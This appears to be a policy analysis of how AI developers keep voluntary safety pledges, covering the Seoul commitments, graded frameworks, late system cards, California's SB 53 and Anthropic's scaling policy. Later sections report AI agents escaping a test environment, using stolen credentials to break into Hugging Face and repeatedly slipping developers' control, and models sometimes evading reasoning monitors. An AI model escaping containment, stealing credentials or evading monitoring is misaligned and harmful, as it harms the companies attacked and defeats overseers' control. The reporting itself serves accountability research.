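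If a company promises in its framework to delay a model when it considers the risk unacceptable, no release can break that promise, because releasing the model shows that the company considered the risk acceptable. Responsible Care's pollution code had a similar flaw. Under the Seoul text, companies were asked to set thresholds that outsiders could assess, so a company arguably breaks the pledge by publishing a vague one.

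Some promises are precise. Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, and an outsider with access to its test records could quickly check whether it does. Naver scored 90% on that criterion, though only 10% overall. Most companies also describe reasonably well how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the 12 scored at least 50% on this.

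Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, but it also lets one careless release lower the standard for everybody. If company A releases a model that can help with serious cyberattacks, company B can say that its similar model adds no risk, and company C can then point to both. On its face, the Seoul pledge applies to each company regardless of what the others do, but clauses like this give it some of the weakness of a conditional pledge, even though the companies never agreed on the conditions.

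Vagueness might be reasonable while the science is uncertain. A company that fixed a precise threshold in 2024 could have chosen the wrong test and then had to follow it or break its word. If the wording stays vague, an auditor could partly make up for it by seeing how the company made its decisions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) names Anthropic and G42 as the most notable companies to have promised outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. But Anthropic's reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

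At the Seoul summit, Ben Garfinkel, who directs the Centre for the Governance of AI, said he expected the pledge to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". So far it has mainly helped the public see which companies have written a safety framework at all. Stelling and colleagues think the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

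The scores warrant caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but it could have influenced the scores, or G42 may simply have learned what SaferAI looks for. They also scored only the frameworks, so a company can do well by making detailed promises it ignores, and a careful company that writes little does badly. This choice affects the ranking. AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of conduct, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead.

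### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that grades AI companies. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute published the average grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

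| Company | Signed in Seoul? | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F |

Signing in Seoul doesn't guarantee a good grade. Z.ai signed but received the same grade as Alibaba, which didn't, and Mistral signed but did worse than Alibaba. The institute explains that Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, since neither company has published a framework.

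The index and the SaferAI study both rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks as the best, but still mediocre. The two ratings aren't fully independent, however. The index's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four groups of criteria, so if SaferAI is wrong about what makes a good framework, the index is probably wrong in some of the same ways.

The institute also isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the panel's members have similar concerns. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was publicly warning about AI the week the index appeared. Another member, Sneha Revanur, founded an advocacy group. A panel with different views might have given the same documents higher grades,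 although it is hard to see how it could have given a good grade to a company with no framework. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades.

Mistral, which didn't answer the survey, told Axios that the method penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so businesses can adapt them and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also warned against letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else, and argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on those companies' power.

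This objection is partly valid for the index as a whole. One of its indicators measures how well a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a company that gives away the weights has little control over this. Outsiders can also test an open model without asking permission, which partly makes up for missing reports. But the objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks. Meta had also released open models, including Llama 3, and it published a framework and received a C-. An open release also makes thresholds more important, because a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. And Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework.

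### After the law began to require frameworks

The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines under European and American law approached. Some of these changes may be real improvements, but we can learn very little from them about the effect of the Seoul pledge, because publishing a framework can't show that a company keeps its word if the law requires it to publish one anyway.

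The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show compliance by signing the code of practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025 edition) quotes the relevant rules. The code calls for measurable risk levels, including at least one the model hasn't reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

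The pledge was therefore only briefly the main reason to publish a framework. By January 2025 the EU's draft code already called for one, so a company that published the following month might have been preparing for the code. Naver was the only original signer to publish its first framework between the Seoul summit and the end of 2024. Nine of the 16 signers met the deadline, but three of them already had frameworks before they made the pledge, and for another five we can't fully separate the effect of the pledge from that of the expected law.

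Revisions are now hard to interpret as well. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's framework went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, with most of the new versions appearing in 2026. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened earlier promises to pause. A company might drop a voluntary promise because it no longer means to keep it, or because its lawyers don't want it fined for breaking it. Stelling and colleagues add that companies often don't publish a list of changes with their reasons, although the Seoul text requires them to explain such changes publicly.

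Researchers can still study promises that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic made this easier in December 2025 by publishing a "Frontier Compliance Framework" separate from its voluntary one. If the company keeps a promise that appears only in the voluntary document, the law is not the obvious explanation.

The pledge may also have helped bring about the laws. In Seoul, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the promises would help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Stelling and colleagues report that legislators have since used the frameworks as a source. Lawmakers would find it easier to require a document that a dozen companies had already written. If the pledge did help, it affected even companies that ignored it, as long as the new laws cover them.

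## Promised safety reports that came late or not at all

AI developers publish a system card with most new models, so outsiders notice quickly when one is missing. In 2025 they noticed gaps at Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, and publicly accused all three of breaking their pledges. Critics pointed out these companies' lapses in the press, whereas participants in the hypocrisy experiments recalled their own in private.

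### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had made this kind of promise three times. In July 2023 it told the White House that it would publish a safety report on each important new model. That October it accepted a G7 code of conduct that asks developers to report publicly on what their systems can and can't do. In Seoul in 2024 it also promised to explain whether outsiders, such as governments, help assess its models' risks.

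On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about the model's safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported on 9 April, in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that critics saw this as a breach of Google's pledges.

A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, said the release was only "experimental" and that a report would follow at the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had by then given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

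Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was only a few pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called its information on safety tests "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its pledges was "inaccurate". On 28 April, when people had been using the model for 34 days, Google added a 17-page document with detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking.

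The press coverage may have hurried Google a little, since the card came out a week after the article and before the full launch that Doshi had mentioned. But Google had already said a report was coming, and it published the card the day it moved the model from "experimental" to "preview", so it may have planned that timing all along.

The pledges' wording also gave Google some leeway. The passages its critics quoted set no deadline, and the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before release. It makes a stronger charge about the promise to explain how outsiders are involved. Google's reports mentioned "third party external testers" but didn't name them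 or reveal whether any government had taken part. Even if the wording allowed the delay, a report that arrives a month late can't help anyone decide whether to start using the model.

On 29 August, PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its pledges, including the Seoul ones (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

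Google did, however, give TIME new details about the testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It said the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had received the model, though only after its release. In April, Google hadn't answered when reporters asked whether the institute had examined it. Google also named three companies that had tested the model: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. The letter can't have prompted Google's fullest technical report, which had already come out in June.

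Google did better with its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025. It published a model card at launch, said it had given the UK institute early access, and named the same three companies among its testers. This was much of what the parliamentarians had asked for. But it is only one release, and Google may have changed its practice for other reasons, such as new European rules. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a B- for sharing information and a C overall, unchanged from the previous edition's overall grade.

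### OpenAI and GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, five days after Nolan and Kahn's article about Google's missing report. It said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Two days later it released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

OpenAI had a decent case under the wording of its pledges, since both the White House and Seoul texts focus on the most advanced models. But the company decides which of its models are the most advanced. A developer that sells a reasoning model and a cheaper general model can always call the second less advanced, even if far more people use it. The cheaper model may also have weaknesses that tests of the stronger one don't reveal.

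OpenAI did publish a system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reported that its internal safety group had found neither model to be highly capable in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. On 14 May it opened a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025), the page contains only some of the company's results, but OpenAI promised to update it periodically, whereas a system card describes a model at launch. Within a month, OpenAI had therefore published part of what its critics wanted, but without acknowledging any obligation to do so.

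OpenAI had already had one lapse that year before the GPT-4.1 decision. In February it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published the safety report 22 days later. Its timing then improved. TIME noted that GPT-5, released in August, had a report on the same day, and OpenAI also published system cards for its major models in 2026. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment that year, but gave it only a C+. By then, critics mostly complained about what the system cards left out.

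### xAI's framework and Grok 4

In Seoul, xAI promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but by then it had only a draft. It set a new deadline of 10 May for the final version. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories, pointed out that xAI missed this deadline too (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*).

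xAI's final framework is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline. Between those dates, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. TIME wrote on 29 August that xAI still hadn't published one. xAI has a short model card for Grok 4 dated 20 August, weeks after the release. TIME may have missed it, or xAI may have posted it later than the date suggests.

xAI's framework covers malicious use and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model. It outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" (xAI (2025)), wording that makes a broken promise hard to identify.

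xAI was more punctual when the law set the deadline. California's Senate Bill 53 began to require such frameworks at the start of 2026, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 31 December. A revised framework is easier to finish on time than a first one, so the comparison isn't quite fair. It is still what we would expect if xAI cared more about fines than about the Midas Project.

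The new document doesn't seem to have impressed outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's panel lowered xAI's overall grade from D to F and its rank from fourth to seventh. It found no procedure connecting the company's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### What public criticism achieved

| What was missing | Due | Published | Delay |
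|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on Deep Research | February 2025 | February 2025 | 22 days |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Never, but some results on 14 May | 30 days for partial results |
| xAI's final framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 days |
| xAI's report on Grok 4 | July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | About six weeks |

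For the reports, "due" here means the day of release, although the pledges didn't set that deadline explicitly.

Google and OpenAI didn't admit to breaking a pledge. Google disputed what counts as a release, and OpenAI disputed what counts as a frontier model. We would expect such excuses from a company defending itself in public. Yet both companies then published at least part of what was missing, and both later released major models with timely safety reports. An evaluator can learn more from a company's next release than from its reply to a journalist.

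The missing reports also received much more attention than the emissions targets that companies had quietly dropped. Reporters and researchers look at a model when it launches, and some of them check for the system card. By the time a climate target for 2020 expires, years after its announcement, hardly anyone is checking whether the company met it.

Criticism of one company didn't obviously make the others more careful. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card days after the reports about Google, though it had probably already settled its launch plans. xAI, however, had three months to respond to the criticism of Google before it released Grok 4, and it still didn't publish a safety report with the model.

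Researchers could measure the effect of criticism by recording the delay between each model's release and its safety report for every major developer since 2023. Suppose Google's average delay fell from 20 days to two after April 2025, while the average at developers nobody had criticised fell from 20 to 15. Criticism would then have cut Google's delay by an estimated 13 days. But uncriticised developers would be hard to find. Meta's report on Llama 4, for example, was about as thin as Google's first one and also drew complaints.

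### When a regulator does the exposing

Much better evidence on public exposure comes from American workplaces. In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects them, began sending a press release to local media and trade publications whenever it fined a facility at least $40,000 for breaking safety rules. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied how other facilities responded.

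Johnson compared areas where a fine was just above the cut-off for a press release with areas where one was just below it. Comparing all areas with and without press releases would be misleading, because large fines are more common in dangerous industries. Suppose OSHA fines one meat plant $41,000 and a similar plant in another town $39,000. Their conduct was almost equally bad, but only the first plant gets a press release. If meat plants near the first one then improve more than those near the second, and the same happens in many such cases, publicity is the likely cause. This method works as long as inspectors don't choose which fines to raise above the cut-off.

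Johnson found that after a press release, other facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* reports that the effect appeared among nearby employers in the same industry, who were probably the most likely to hear about the case and think it applied to them.

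This gives some hope that exposing one AI developer will influence its rivals, but OSHA had powers that AI watchdogs lack. Before publicising a case, OSHA inspected the facility and fined the employer under rules that applied to other employers too. Nearby employers could therefore expect the same treatment for the same conduct. The Midas Project and PauseAI can't inspect or fine a company, so they have to argue from public documents about a promise that the company worded itself.

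OSHA also publicised cases by a fixed rule, whereas campaigners choose their targets. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group was also worried about other companies but focused on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). An American or Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that the group would leave it alone.

The press releases may have worked mainly for a reason other than fear of fines. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes that weaker unions and the decline of local news may reduce the effect. Workers at a meat plant care about its safety because they can get hurt. A missing system card doesn't put an AI developer's engineers in particular danger, but they are expensive to replace and can easily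 move to a competitor. If enough of them care about safety pledges, publicizing broken ones could put pressure on the developer even without a regulator.

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) gives such complaints a legal basis, because it requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of the developers it covers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

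The law therefore lets the company decide what to promise but penalizes it for breaking that promise. The penalty is small for a large developer. If a launch were worth $10 million a day, the maximum fine would equal the money lost by delaying it about two and a half hours. The bad publicity from an official finding could cost the company more than the fine.

Under such a law, a company can also protect itself by promising less. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for ten dangers, and another promises to run "appropriate" tests. If each tests for eight, only the first has clearly broken its framework. To avoid rewarding the second company, the law needs minimum standards or people who read the frameworks critically.

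The Midas Project made its first accusation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group thought OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research if the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk but, according to the Midas Project, didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing it.

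OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had tried to clarify its intention in the model's safety report, which gave a narrower reading of when the safeguards apply. OpenAI may have always meant this, but a rule doesn't constrain a disputed release very much if the company can explain what the rule means in a document that accompanies that release.

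### The missing risk tiers

The second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI also promised to assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier has its own safeguards.

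OpenAI then released a preview of its GPT-5.6 model in June, the full version in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards mentions the tiers. In an analysis reported on 14 September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It had tested the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how its practices match particular regulations.

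This answer is only partly convincing. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, so following it can't replace that part of the newer one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, or acting on its own in ways that would be theft if a person did them. In July, two months before Astra's release, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which makes it hard to see why OpenAI would leave out this category.

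OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence in its safety overview for Astra. It reported that models of this class could sometimes evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mostly when researchers told them to try, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. But without a tier, readers can't tell which safeguards OpenAI had promised to apply.

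OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers internally. The dispute would then be about whether its framework, or the law, required it to publish them. The state could find out whether OpenAI assigned them by asking for the company's records, which the Midas Project has no power to do.

### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, two months after the Midas Project's analysis, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53, so the suit may never resolve the dispute over the missing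 risk tiers.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI matters for pledges because Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the company deceived the public with its promises about safety and security. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the court accepts his argument, a developer could face penalties for misleading people about its safety work even where no AI law required it to promise anything. Developers might then keep their promises more carefully, or replace them with vaguer ones.

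The state can also demand evidence. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. His office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. In the complaint, his office describes what OpenAI handed over as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations.

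OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said that since the attack it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the organisations affected, and strengthened its safeguards. In August it had also asked California to tighten SB 53, for example by requiring developers to monitor models during training for attempts to break into other companies' systems (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

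The suit can't have caused most of these steps, because they came before it, although the prospect of legal action may have. If OpenAI's next system card includes the risk tiers, that would be clearer evidence that the suit had an effect. If rivals that the state hasn't sued also start to follow their own frameworks more closely, that would resemble what Johnson found among the neighbours of the workplaces that OSHA named.

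## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and the pause pledges of its rivals

A developer can publish an overdue safety report in a few weeks and lose little by it, but if it stops work on its next model, it may lose its place among the leading companies. Anthropic nevertheless promised, alone, in September 2023 to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework any AI developer had published. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with much weaker ones and explained why.

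### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 safeguards would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping somebody make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean causing something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

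Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models too capable for it to make safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. If a model turned out to have passed the next level during training, the company would lock down the model's weights, and its executives would discuss whether to delete them.

Anthropic designed its tests to give an early warning by triggering at about one-sixth of the dangerous level of "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods). The company would repeat the tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. If a model at 100 units narrowly avoided triggering them, the danger would start at about 600 units. The next tests would come at 400, so Anthropic would still have time to stop.

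Anthropic said openly that the policy "can and likely will be amended over time". The board had to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", but it could imagine a "substantial loosening" in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It said it would consult governments before loosening the policy in this way.

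Anthropic's pledge made no exception for ordinary competition. In a footnote, the company wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The pledge was therefore an individual one that depended very little on what rivals did.

### Changes before the first real test

A year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Versions 2.1 (2025) and 2.2 of the policy use the same words. Meanwhile, the company changed several of its more specific promises, which it lists in the changelog to version 3.0 (2026).

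| Version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests after six months of improvements to a model instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin; early signs of self-copying lead to more testing instead of ASL-3 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No promise to define the next level in advance; new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state |

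Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more freedom to respond to competitors. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote now let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. In 2023 it had imagined loosening its rules for a more extreme reason, something like a rogue state.

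Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promise to define the next safety level in time. In 2023 it had said that before training any model that needed ASL-3, it would define the capabilities that required ASL-4 and design tests for early signs of them. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, when it was probably already training Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It released the model 52 days later.

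Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. In the same update, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources develop weapons, which fulfilled part of its promise. The 2023 text required a definition of capabilities and tests, but not finished ASL-4 safeguards, which Williams and Freund say Anthropic never clearly defined. Anthropic at best partly kept the promise as originally worded, but it didn't violate the wording in force when Opus 4 came out.

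Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. It reasoned that the main danger came from many users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This may well be right, but relaxing a standard about a week before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to suspect that the company would otherwise have missed it.

Anthropic has also admitted smaller lapses. When it published version 2.0, for example, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late.

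### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The release of Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best evidence that the pledge had an effect. Anthropic hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer make a good case that it wasn't, so it activated them as a precaution. The safeguards include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security and paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks.

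Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better classifiers to comply with its policy, and that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs". Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and its partners' platforms, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Many of them had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal that somebody senior was responsible for.

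Karnofsky works for the company whose policy he is praising, but his account is specific, and parts of it are unflattering. He is unsure whether the resistance to jailbreaks was worth the effort. He thinks the effect on security was mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard was meant to achieve.

It is harder to say what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic notes that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. If they were following its example, comparing Anthropic with them would understate the pledge's effect. If they had their own reasons, such as fear of lawsuits or new laws, Anthropic might have built classifiers for the same reasons, though perhaps later. Either way, Anthropic could add these safeguards while continuing to sell its models, and it never had to choose between a long pause and breaking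 its promise.

### What Anthropic will still do alone

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

| What the models can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
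|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Apply the same safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | Show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to succeed |
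| Sabotage work that people rely on them to do | Describe the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the risk in public reports | Show that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate the work of large teams of top researchers | Start ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test models for bad intentions | Protect models against the strongest states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

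Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own in the first and third rows. The gap between what it expects to do alone and that standard is much wider in the fourth row, where Anthropic says it can't guarantee that such advanced models will be safe.

To make up for this, the company promises more information. Every three to six months it has to publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It has to estimate the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it has to say so, and the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic rejected this kind of justification in its 2023 footnote. Outside experts have to review a report only if it both covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one in the table's last row) and has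 had so much removed that readers can't judge the risk for themselves.

Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "public goals" on which it grades itself. One goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its rewards programme combined, by 1 January 2027. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. If its account is right, this is decent follow-through. Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach, which makes it more likely to meet them, but it had only "moderate confidence" in this one, so the goal wasn't trivial.

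In an appendix, the company still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which involve a highly capable model:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case. It must then match their safeguards before it continues.

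Neither promise applies if a single close competitor is careless, or so secretive that nobody can tell whether it is. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It also promises to try to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

### The versions since February 2026

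Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. In version 3.1 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, a promise that is almost impossible to break. Version 3.2 was a more substantial improvement because it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was slightly weaker. The company now has to show the full report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance as it had promised earlier. The others get a version with minimal redactions.

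The company has also twice redefined what counts as automating AI research, which matters because both promises to delay depend on the definition. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example of doubled speed, an industry that normally improves ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold, which is two years of progress in one.

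But Anthropic wouldn't count a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the speed of research, but the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. The distinction is sensible, but it would be more reassuring if someone outside the company decided when it applies.

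Anthropic may have since reached one of these thresholds. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) says the company announced ahead of its stock market listing that it had activated part of the policy. The article is weak evidence because it is AI-written and relies on the headline and introduction of a Financial Times report. If Anthropic has activated the part about automated research, the promises to delay could soon matter.

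### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic begins its case for the change by pointing out that the risk of catastrophe depends on all developers, but how much one company can reduce that risk varies with its type. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless developer, so a lone pause may achieve little against misuse. A company can do more about accidents with its own models. Suppose four developers each have a 2% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe, independently of one another. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 7.8%. If one developer pauses, it falls to 5.9%, a reduction of almost a quarter.

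Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they are willing to hold a model back.

Anthropic's next premise is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the example with four developers, the pause does harm overall only if it raises each remaining developer's risk by a third, from 2% to about 2.7%. That might happen if customers and researchers moved to the other developers and they raced each other harder, but it seems less likely for a pause of a few weeks. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

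Any developer can also believe that it is the careful one. If all four in the example believe this, each will conclude that it shouldn't pause, and none will. Anthropic may be right about itself, but an outsider can't accept the argument from every company that makes it.

Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause mainly as an opportunity. If so, they differ from the players in the two-company games, who would all rather be careful together than race together. Such companies would race whatever others promised, so conditional pledges wouldn't help. He also expects that a company that paused alone today would look deluded and alarmist, whereas Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal of danger that moved others to act. No company has tried pausing alone, so neither side has much evidence.

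The third premise is that if declaring a threshold reached means stopping for years, a company's staff will look for reasons not to declare it. The evidence is unclear enough for them to find some. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but these tests don't prove that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available.

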